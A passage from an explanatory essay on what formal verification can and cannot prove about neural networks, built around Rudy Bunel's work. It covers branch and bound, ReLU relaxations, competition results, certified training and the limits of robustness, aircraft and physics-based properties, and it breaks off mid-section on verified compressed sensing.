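# What Formal Verification Can and Cannot Guarantee About Neural Networks in Rudy Bunel's Work

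## What a verification result says

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Computer scientists first developed such proofs for programs written by people. Applying them to networks, whose behaviour comes from training, is more recent and considerably harder.

Rudy Bunel, a researcher at Google DeepMind with a doctorate from Oxford, has worked on neural network verification since 2017, almost always with co-authors. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, treated verification as an optimisation problem. His 2019 Oxford thesis, *Formal verification of neural networks*, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and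 colleagues, 2020) developed this approach further. At DeepMind he has since worked on networks proved correct for one mathematical task, described in *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024), and on an image watermarking system, described in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The verification papers centre on branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into cases and discards each case that provably contains no failure. The tool that won the field's 2026 contest also uses branch and bound, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

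### The form of the claim

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each label the image might carry. The label with the highest score is the classification. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and usually passes every result through a simple non-linear unit. In the networks that Bunel's papers study, that unit is mostly the ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines the whole network as the composition of its layers, with each layer's output serving as the next one's input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the network is a fixed mathematical function, and a precise statement about it is either true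 or false.

The claims in the 2018 and 2020 papers all have one form. Take a network f, a bounded set of inputs C and a property P of the output. The claim is then:

for every input x in C, the output f(x) satisfies P.

Bunel and colleagues let P be any combination, by "and" and "or", of linear inequalities on the outputs. That covers a good deal, including safety rules for a controller, but the commonest case is local robustness, the property that a classifier's label stays the same throughout a small ball around one input. Start from an image u to which the classifier gives label k. Let C contain every image in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of u by more than ε. Mathematicians call this set the L-infinity ball of radius ε. Let P be the condition that label k keeps the highest score. Written out, the claim is:

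for every x with |xᵢ − uᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every other label j.

The 2020 experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, used ε values between 0.11 and 0.175, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The meaning of a robustness proof depends on how k is chosen. The 2020 paper's general definition uses the label attached to a training image, but its MNIST experiments use the label the network predicts. A proof with the predicted label shows that the classification does not change inside the ball, but not that it is correct. For example, a network that misclassifies a 4 as a 9 can still be proved robust around that image.

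Verification is used to prove that small changes to an image don't change its label, rather than that the label is correct, because the first property is easy to state mathematically. Bollig explains that nobody can define mathematically which images show a dog, and anyone who could would have little need for the network.

### What testing leaves open

Testing evaluates a network only at chosen inputs, and a small example in Bollig's notes shows how this can mislead. The network has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. Its output is a sum of ReLU values with positive weights, plus 0.07, which proves that the output is at least 0.07 for every input. Tests at (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) give 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, from which a tester could reasonably guess that the network computes the larger of its two inputs, with a small error. However, all three tests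 used positive numbers. At (−10, −10), the larger input is −10, but the output is 0.07.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes the input set as effectively infinite, so running more tests helps less than one might hope. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the L-infinity ball around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a 237-digit number, in addition to all the points between them. A counterexample is an input in C for which P fails. Bunel and colleagues state that a proof must show "that no counter-examples can exist, and not simply that none could be found".

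### A network small enough to check by hand

The running example of the 2020 paper has two ReLUs. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, and it computes:

- a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)
- b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)
- y = −a − b

The task is to prove that y > −5 for every such input.

The two ReLUs receive opposite numbers, so at most one of them is active at a time. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, a equals that sum and b is 0. If the sum is negative, b equals its absolute value and a is 0. Either way, y = −|x₁ + x₂|. The sum has its largest absolute value at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), where it is 4 and −4, so the exact minimum of y is −4. This is a complete verification proof that y > −5 everywhere on the square, with a margin of 1 between the worst output and the value at which the property would fail.

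The property y > −3, however, is false. The input (2, 2) is a counterexample, since it gives a = 4, b = 0 and y = −4. The counterexamples fill two triangles at opposite corners that together cover a sixteenth of the square, so random testing would soon find one. The property y > −3.99 is also false, but its triangles cover only one part in 160,000 of the square, and a thousand random tests would miss them more than 99% of the time.

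Both verdicts came from the minimum of y, and the papers turn every property into a question about a minimum. The property y > −5 is true because the minimum of y + 5 is 1, which is also the margin. The property y > −3 is false because the minimum of y + 3 is −1, and the input that attains it is the counterexample. In general, to check a property of the form c·f(x) > d, one adds a final layer that computes c·f(x) − d. The property is true if the minimum of this quantity over C is positive, and false if it is negative or zero, since the inequality is strict. For conditions joined by "and", the quantity to minimize is the smallest of the individual quantities, and for conditions joined by "or", it is the largest. For local robustness on ten digits, it is the smallest of nine differences, each being the score of label k minus the score of another label. Its minimum over the ball is positive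 exactly when label k scores higher than every other label throughout the ball.

A positive lower bound is enough for this, so the exact minimum is not needed. A lower bound is a value that the output provably never falls below on C.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

The abstract of *Formal verification of neural networks* lists two possible results of a verification attempt, a formal proof or concrete cases that violate the property. In practice, the program can also stop with neither. Liu and colleagues label these three results "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

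A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any property it accepts as input is true or false. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes fails to reach an answer, but any property it proves is true.

Two entrants in the 2026 competition illustrate the distinction. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, is incomplete. It first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the output, and returns "unknown" if neither step succeeds. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches further around the most extreme outputs, and can report a property as proved when none of the outputs it has found violate it. These are test results, which its developer, Sarthak Das, describes as high-confidence but unsound.

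The competition's scoring gives an idea of how the field ranks these failings. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong result loses 150. One wrong result therefore cancels the points from fifteen correct ones.

Two terms in the papers can mislead readers. Bunel and colleagues call an algorithm "unsound" if it can only show that some false properties are false. A plain counterexample search fits that description, but it is not unsound under the usual definition as long as it never reports a proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes this difference in terminology. "Satisfiable" is more misleading because it sounds like good news. A problem is satisfiable when a counterexample exists, which means the property is false, and "unsat" in a results table means the property was proved.

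An outsider can also check a counterexample more easily than a proof, by running the input through the network and looking at the output. In the 2020 experiments, a baseline that handed the whole problem to a general-purpose solver returned several incorrect counterexamples on a vehicle-collision data set, and the evaluation rules gave no credit for invalid ones. A bare verdict of "proved" cannot be checked this quickly, so anyone who relies on it must trust that the verifier is sound.

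"No answer" is the easiest outcome to misread. If a verifier for the two-ReLU network computes only that a and b each lie between 0 and 4, without accounting for the fact that they cannot both be large, the best it can conclude is that y is at least −8. That bound is too weak to prove either y > −5 or y > −3. If a search for counterexamples has also found nothing, the result is "unknown" for both properties, although the first is true and the second is false. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls such a result inconclusive and prescribes a more precise analysis.

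Complete verifiers can also end without an answer, because time runs out. Bunel and colleagues compared several on 188 properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, settled 149 of them (79.26 per cent) within two hours each. The best of the new methods settled 185 (98.40 per cent) within one hour. It therefore found definite answers for at least 36 properties that Reluplex had left open. The networks were the same, so those missing answers reflected the method and the time limit.

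A good tool can miss a counterexample, so a failed search is not reliable evidence that none exists. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. A timeout is not reliable evidence that a property is false either, as the 36 aircraft properties show. The share of properties proved is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the rest were disproved by a counterexample and how many timed out and may be true or false.

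### What a proof covers

A sound proof establishes that a property holds for every input in a specified set, which no amount of testing can do when the set is infinite. In the two-ReLU network, y > −5 holds at every point in the input set, so no attacker can find an exception there. The proof covers only this network, this set and this property. If the inputs may range from −3 to 3, the minimum drops to −6 and y > −5 is false. If further training moves the weight on a from −1 to −1.3, the output at (2, 2) becomes −5.2 and the property is false again. The original theorem remains true in both cases, but it doesn't apply to the larger input set or the retrained network, so any guarantee about either needs a new proof.

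## How the proof is computed and why it may not finish

Branch and bound starts by computing a lower bound on the output over the whole input set. If the bound is high enough, it proves the property at once. If not, the program divides the set into smaller cases, where bounds are usually tighter. Bunel and colleagues describe this as a loop over a list of open cases, with the property rewritten so that it holds when the output is positive:

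1. Pick a case from the list. Their own programs take the one with the lowest bound.
2. Split it into parts that together cover all of it.
3. For each part, compute a lower bound, and also run the network on a few inputs from that part.
4. If one of those inputs gives zero or less, stop, because it is a counterexample. If a part's lower bound is positive, discard the part. Otherwise add it to the list.

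When the list is empty, the property is proved, because every input lay in some part and every part had a positive bound. If time runs out while parts remain on the list, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

### Two ways to split a small network

In the two-ReLU network, a and b are the ReLUs of x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and y = −a − b. The property to prove is again y > −5. The fastest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each number in the network. It gives the earlier lower bound of −8, because a and b can each be as large as 4. That is too low to prove the property, so the program has to split the problem into smaller ones.

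One option is to split on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then b is 0 and a is at most 4, so y ≥ −4.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 4, so y ≥ −4.

Both bounds are above −5, so the program discards both cases and the proof finishes after one split. This works only if the program uses the new condition at both ReLUs. If it applied x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 to a but not to b, then b could still be 4 and the bound would still be −8.

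The other option is to split the square of inputs. Halving it at x₁ = 0 improves the bound only to −6 in each half. Halving each half again at x₂ = 0 gives four smaller squares, each with a bound of −4, which is enough for the proof. Input splitting takes three splits here and ReLU splitting takes one, but on other problems input splitting can take fewer. In the 2020 experiments, a method that splits the inputs was the best on aircraft networks with five inputs but did badly on images with 784 pixels.

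The same loop would disprove y > −3 as soon as it ran the network at the counterexample (2, 2).

### Tighter bounds

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. They usually come from a relaxation, an easier problem that includes every behaviour of the network and some that the network can't produce. The lowest output in the relaxed problem can't be higher than the network's true minimum, so it is a valid lower bound.

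The standard relaxation of a ReLU is a triangle. Suppose the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU is flat at zero from l to 0 and then rises to height u. The relaxation allows every point between this graph and the straight line joining its two ends:

output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

All three conditions are linear, so finding the lowest possible y is a linear program, which means minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Good general-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

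In the two-ReLU network, l is −4 and u is 4 for both units. The sloping line gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, and the property is proved with no split at all. (The 2020 paper prints −3 for this bound, which can't be right, since the input (2, 2) gives −4.)

The relaxation allows values that the network cannot produce. When x₁ + x₂ = 0, it allows a = b = 2, although the network gives 0 for both. The bound is still exact here because the true minimum is also −4, but in deeper networks the slack in one layer carries into the next. Reluplex, an earlier verifier, uses an even looser relaxation. It replaces the sloping line with the condition output ≤ u, which allows a = b = 4 and brings the bound back to −8.

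### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning any 3-SAT problem into a verification problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The translation has three parts:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r.
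- Each clause becomes a ReLU expression. For "p or q or not r" it is 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which equals 1 if at least one of the three holds and 0 if none does.
- The output adds up the clauses, so with n clauses it reaches n only when all of them hold.

The property "the output stays below n" is then false exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, and the counterexample is the solution.

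Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction needs another part to exclude those values. The part printed in the paper's appendix fails because it accepts an input of 0.5, but this is easy to fix. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the property can exempt any input that makes the expression positive.

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no known method is. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas translated into verification problems. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the known answers help expose bugs in verifiers.

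The number of cases in branch and bound can also grow exponentially. Each ReLU whose input sign is left undecided by the bounds has two possible states, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ cases. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, if the bounds leave all of them undecided.

However, this is a worst case, and it can't be used to predict how long a particular network will take. Bounds often show that many ReLUs are fixed on or off before any are split, and ruling out one case also rules out every combination that includes it. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. Still, because the problem is NP-complete, no algorithm can be guaranteed to be fast on every network unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm.

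### What the experiments found

The best new method settled more of the aircraft properties than Reluplex, and it reached Reluplex's total about a hundred times sooner, because its bounds were tighter and it needed far fewer cases. Each case took longer than with earlier verifiers. On a sample of 20 properties, Bunel and colleagues measured 1.81 seconds per case for their method, 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, another earlier verifier. Estimating which input was most worth splitting, instead of always halving the widest range, cut the number of cases about tenfold.

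The comparison slightly favours the new methods. They used Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs, while Reluplex and Planet kept their original solver, GLPK, which may be slower.

Image networks were much harder to verify. The MNIST experiments used a network with 4,804 activation units and a reduced version with 1,226. As a first filter, the researchers used "simple" properties, those that a mixed-integer baseline (which encodes each ReLU's state as a 0 or 1) could solve within 100 seconds. Three earlier verifiers, Reluplex, Planet and Neurify, timed out on every one, as did one of the team's own methods, which recomputed the tightest available bounds for every layer after each split.

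BaBSR, the method that did best, used looser bounds. It scored all the undecided ReLUs in a single backward pass through the network and split the one with the highest score. On the larger network it clearly beat the mixed-integer baseline. On the reduced network its lead shrank as the properties got harder, and the baseline was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. The researchers suspect the scores became less reliable after many splits.

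They also varied one feature at a time in a set of 27 small networks. More inputs and wider layers, which contain more ReLUs, made verification slower. A small margin also clearly slowed verification, for both true and false properties. This makes sense because a loose bound can prove a property that holds with a large margin but not one that barely holds. Most methods slowed down on the same problems, so the difficulty seems to come partly from the problems themselves, though 27 networks is a small sample.

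The researchers identified solving linear programs as the main bottleneck. Solving one took more than two seconds on the larger MNIST network and 0.17 seconds on the reduced one. At two seconds each, a solver can finish at most 1,800 in an hour, enough to try every combination of states for only ten ReLUs.

### Faster bounds

A verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program exactly, because any valid lower bound will work if it is high enough to prove the property. The calculation for the two-ReLU network above just added two inequalities, without using a solver. Bunel's later work on bounds builds on this idea.

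*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) breaks the relaxed problem into small pieces, one for each part of the network, and applies adjustable penalties to any mismatch between them. Every setting of the penalties gives a valid bound, so the program can improve them step by step and stop at any point. The steps resemble ordinary passes through a network, so they run well on graphics processors (GPUs). A 2021 follow-up by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used these bounds inside branch and bound and cut average verification times by factors of up to 50 on robustness properties.

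In 2020, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, including Bunel, tried a tighter relaxation. The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, while their semidefinite relaxation also constrains how units vary together. Such relaxations normally need so much memory that they are practical only for small networks, and the paper's main advance was to reduce the memory needed. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and proved locally robust. On two networks trained without verification in mind, the method raised verified accuracy from 1 to 88 per cent on MNIST and from 6 to 40 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

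α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, combines these methods. Ladner and colleagues describe the tool as bounding each non-linear unit with straight lines, carrying the resulting inequalities through the network on a GPU, and adjusting the lines to improve the final bound. Branch and bound then handles the cases this bound leaves undecided, and the tool's developers cite Bunel's 2018 paper for that step.

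It is still unclear how much splitting is worth doing. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a bounding method that, without splitting, beat two strong branch-and-bound verifiers on its benchmarks. Each verifier had 150 seconds per problem. The method can also replace the bounding step inside branch and bound, so the two approaches can be combined.

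### Training networks that are easier to verify

Another response is to change the network, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, including Bunel, did in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). During training, their method computes interval bounds for a small ball around each image and penalizes the network if those bounds allow a wrong label. The network gradually learns weights for which even these crude bounds are informative. But the penalty also restricts what the network can learn, so ordinary accuracy tends to fall.

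Two later papers by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues looked for a better compromise. The first, from 2022, trained on deliberately harmful inputs from a larger region than the one to be verified, used interval bounds as a milder penalty, and left the rest of the proof to branch and bound. The second, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. One of its methods, MTL-IBP, minimizes

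(1 − α) × (loss on an attacked input) + α × (loss computed from interval bounds).

An α near 0 favours resistance to the attacks used in training, and an α near 1 favours easy proofs.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed these networks as a benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Radii are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

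| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

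The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for radius 8/255 classifies 57 per cent of images correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the one trained for radius 2/255. For the 8/255 network, barely a third of images are both classified correctly and proved robust.

The first two rows also show that verified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wide network's verified accuracy is about six percentage points lower, but its timeout rate is nearly eight points higher. If every property that timed out were true, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard one 72.62 per cent. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but the verifier timed out too often to settle the comparison.

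### How large a network can be verified now

The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (the weights and constants fixed by training). Network size is hard to interpret without the property being verified and the set of inputs, so the table gives all three for some of the competition's benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | What the verifier must prove |
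|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the advice given, many over wide ranges of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label unchanged within radius 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Label unchanged under tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Estimated distance close to the requested one, for small input ranges |
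| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Label unchanged when between one pixel value and all of them vary |

A large network can be easy to verify if few inputs vary or the changes are tiny, because most of its ReLUs then stay in one state. The aircraft networks are about 10,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but many of their properties cover far more varied situations. These are the sizes of the networks in the problems set, whether or not they were solved.

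Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which computes bounds but never splits, produced 544 proofs. The difference gives a rough idea of what splitting adds, although α,β-CROWN also had a GPU and much more tuning. Vibecheck, which also uses branch and bound on a GPU, came second with 3,108 problems settled. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

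A success rate of 94 per cent partly reflects the choice of problems. Organizers normally limit each benchmark to six hours in total, so proposers have to pick problems that a verifier might solve in minutes. The aircraft properties now get 116 seconds each, compared with two hours in the 2020 experiments. But some proposers make their benchmarks harder by removing properties that a quick method can already prove.

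Language models are far above this range. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Like other language models, it is a transformer. The competition uses two vision transformers to test robustness on CIFAR-10, and both are more than ten million times smaller than Kimi K2. They have two or three layers, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the networks' designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The two networks classify only about 60 per cent of the images correctly.

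The competition includes one language benchmark, with tasks such as detecting when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier checks only the classifier and takes the language model's output as given.

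## Whether the proved property is the one that matters

A sound proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Most of the results so far concern local robustness, and it is easy to tell which inputs the ball in that property includes and excludes.

### What a ball around an image covers

Bunel and colleagues used a radius of 0.14 in some of their 2020 MNIST experiments, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A proof at that radius covers every image made by changing each of the 784 pixels independently by up to 0.14, including many patterns of faint speckle that no pen or scanner would produce. But it usually doesn't cover the same digit moved one pixel to the right, a shift that a person would hardly notice. At the edge of a stroke, that shift can turn a black pixel almost white, a change of nearly 1, or about seven times the radius.

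A larger ball can't solve this. At radius 0.5, every ball contains the grey image with every pixel at 0.5, because no pixel value is further than 0.5 from the middle. A classifier that was robust at this radius around both a 3 and an 8 would have to give the grey image both labels. The property therefore becomes impossible to satisfy well before the radius reaches the nearly 1 that a shift requires. Covering shifts requires a different set of inputs, such as the small camera movements in one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks.

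Each proof also concerns a single image. Verified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, is a statistic about a test set, and it proves nothing about an image outside that set. Someone could run the verifier on a new image, but without the true label they could prove only that the predicted label is stable, not that it is correct.

Researchers use balls largely because they lack a better set of inputs. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) says that ideally one would verify a property for all "reasonable" inputs, but that it is hard to say what a reasonable input to a digit reader is. It settles for balls around test images, assuming that inputs close to real examples are reasonable too. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) accepts that the practical relevance of such balls is open to question, but defends them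 as a "useful canonical model" of what makes robust classifiers hard to build. Bunel co-authored both papers.

That defence seems fair. The property takes one line to state, and a counterexample is an obvious defect, since two nearly identical images get different labels. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a network that passes may have many other faults. The property has also been a good test bed, since most of the papers below reuse bounding methods that researchers first developed for image classifiers.

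### From advice to aircraft

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as their case study. The collision-avoidance properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds that are not centred on a recorded encounter. One property requires the network to advise a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

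However, these properties constrain the network's advice, not the distance between the aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that satisfying them doesn't prove the system safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn command and on what the system advises a second later. The prototype has 45 networks and switches between them according to its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft reach the same altitude.

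Bak and Tran analysed the whole loop under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backward from collisions one second at a time. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. If no path led back to a starting point outside the system's operating range, the system with this rounding was safe.

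The safety proof failed, and when they refined the grid, they found cases in which the original system, without rounding, also allows collisions. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed. This was an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about any system in service. But researchers had been proving properties of these networks for five years, and those proofs did not rule out the collisions.

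In *DRIP*, Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) proved a property of the whole loop for a much simpler system, a simulated ground robot that has to avoid an obstacle. Its controller has two hidden layers of ten units each. The robot's next state is a known linear function of its current state and the controller's command.

Their method also works backward, computing a region guaranteed to contain every state from which the robot would be in the obstacle one step later. The first estimate is too large, so the program repeatedly recomputes the bounds over the smaller region it has just found. After 15 rounds, the region lay entirely within the obstacle. The robot can therefore be in the obstacle at the next step only if it is already there, so a robot that starts outside never enters.

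This is the kind of guarantee the aircraft rules lack, but it applies to a mathematical model of a robot. The model has no random disturbances, and the proof covers positions only at the time steps, not between them. A controller that never moved the robot could also satisfy the property.

### Physical laws, label meanings and output length

Other papers that Bunel co-wrote extended verification to different properties of the output. Qin and colleagues trained networks to predict the next state of a pendulum with friction from its height, horizontal position and angular velocity ω. Such a pendulum can't gain energy, so the predicted state should never have more energy than the current one. The energy is

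E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the mass, l the length, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Because the formula contains a square, the linear methods of the branch-and-bound papers don't apply directly. Qin and colleagues relaxed the property as well as the network.

The regions checked were still balls, now centred on test states. At radius 0.02, a slow brute-force check on a fine grid confirmed the property for 74 per cent of the test states, and the relaxation proved it for 70 per cent. At radius 0.06, the gap grew to 22 percentage points.

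They then compared two networks with similar test accuracy, one of which they had trained with an extra penalty for breaking the energy rule. They could prove that the rule held within a radius of 0.06 of 64 per cent of test states for that network and 35 per cent for the other. Over 200 predicted steps, the first network's pendulum followed the true motion much more closely and came to rest at the bottom, while the second's kept swinging. Checking the property revealed a fault that test accuracy had missed, although this is only one pair of networks. The rule is also far from a full description of a pendulum, because a network that always predicted a pendulum hanging at rest would satisfy it everywhere.

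The same paper has a property based on the meaning of labels. In a self-driving car, mistaking a dog for a cat may be harmless, but mistaking a tree for another car is not. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took distances between labels from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and required that

Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ 0.23,

where i is the true label, d(i, j) is its distance from label j, and P(j | x) is the probability the network gives to j. They chose the threshold so that two vehicles, or two animals, count as similar. For radii up to 6/255, the method left fewer than 0.9 per cent of test images undecided. Unlike a proof that the predicted label is stable, this one rules out a network that confidently calls a truck a cat. It deliberately allows one that calls a truck a ship.

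Wang and colleagues studied output length. A network that produces text can be made to produce overly long output, which wastes computing power and may break software that expects a short answer. By replacing words at random, they got a German-to-English translation network to produce 312 tokens (words or pieces of words) from an input of six. They attempted proofs only on a much smaller network, which reads an image of one to three handwritten digits and lists them. They tried to prove that the list is never longer than the correct one.

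With a limit of 30 minutes per image, the solver proved the property for many images at small radii but left many undecided at larger ones. In some cases the network did violate the property. For example, after a small change to an image of a 6 and a 1, it read the image as 6, 1, 1. But a network that read the same image as 9, 9 would satisfy the property even though both digits are wrong.

### Random networks and differential equations

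Some networks draw part of their weights at random on every run to express uncertainty, and real sensors add random noise to the input. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verify properties of averages in such cases. For example, they verify that the network's expected confidence in each label stays below a threshold for every noise distribution in a stated set. A classifier should satisfy this property on images unlike any it was trained to recognise.

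They measured how well a network separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones by the chance that it ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, they raised the provable minimum from 0 to 29 per cent, even if an attacker makes small changes to the images. The true value may be much higher, but random ranking would score 50 per cent, so the guarantee is still too weak to show that the network is useful as a detector.

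*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) deals with networks that solve differential equations. Such a network takes a time and a place and returns a quantity such as the concentration of a pollutant. Its residual at a point is the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation there. The property to be proved is that the residual stays below a tolerance at every point and that the errors at the start time and at the boundaries stay within similar limits.

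One example shows why testing isn't enough. For a network that models a process important in groundwater contamination, the largest squared residual was 0.0011 across 10,000 random points but 21.09 across a million. The verifier then proved that the squared residual is at most 21.34 everywhere, so the larger sample had come close to the worst case and the network had failed to learn the equation. The proof took about four weeks (2.4 million seconds) on a laptop.

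Even a tiny residual does not guarantee an accurate solution. Take the equation u′ = 10u with u(0) = 0, whose solution is u = 0 at all times. The function

u(t) = 0.0001 × (e¹⁰ᵗ − 1)

also starts at 0, and its residual u′ − 10u is only 0.001 throughout. At t = 1, however, it has reached 2.2. Eiras and colleagues say plainly that their method gives no formal guarantee about the error in the solution, though the two errors were correlated in their tests on one equation. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) connects them under additional regularity conditions, and *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) argues that complete certification needs lower bounds on the error as well as upper ones.

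### A property that is the whole task

All of these are partial specifications, so a network can satisfy them and still give wrong answers. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel and colleagues looked for a task where the property could be correctness itself. They chose sparse recovery, which means reconstructing a list of mostly zeros from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose that exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is non-zero, and that there are two measurements:

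- y₁ = x₁ + x₃
- y₂ = x₂ + x₃

If the measurements are (0.7, 0), the non-zero number must be x₁. If they are (0, 0.7), it must be x₂, and if they are (0.7, 0.7), it must be x₃. Without the assumption of a single non-zero number, the last result could also come from x₁ = x₂ = 0.7.

In general, a signal x has n numbers, and multiplying it by a fixed m × n table of weights, the sensing matrix, gives m measurements, with m smaller than n. In the main experiments exactly five of the numbers are non-zero, and each of those lies between 0.5 and 1. The network receives the measurements and returns a score zᵢ for each position i. A positive score means "non-zero" and a negative one means "zero". The verifier has to prove two conditions for every position i and every valid signal x:

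- if xᵢ ≥ 0.5, then zᵢ > 0;
- if xᵢ = 0, then zᵢ < 0.

If both hold at every position, the network always identifies exactly the right positions. An ordinary system of linear equations then gives the values.

### Branching on patterns of zeros

For n = 50, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose the five non-zero positions (the paper prints 2.1 billion). Checking each pattern separately would be slow, so the researchers found a way to bound the network over all of them at once. The method repeatedly minimizes a weighted sum of the inputs. To do this, the program finds the least each position could contribute if non-zero, then adds the five lowest contributions.

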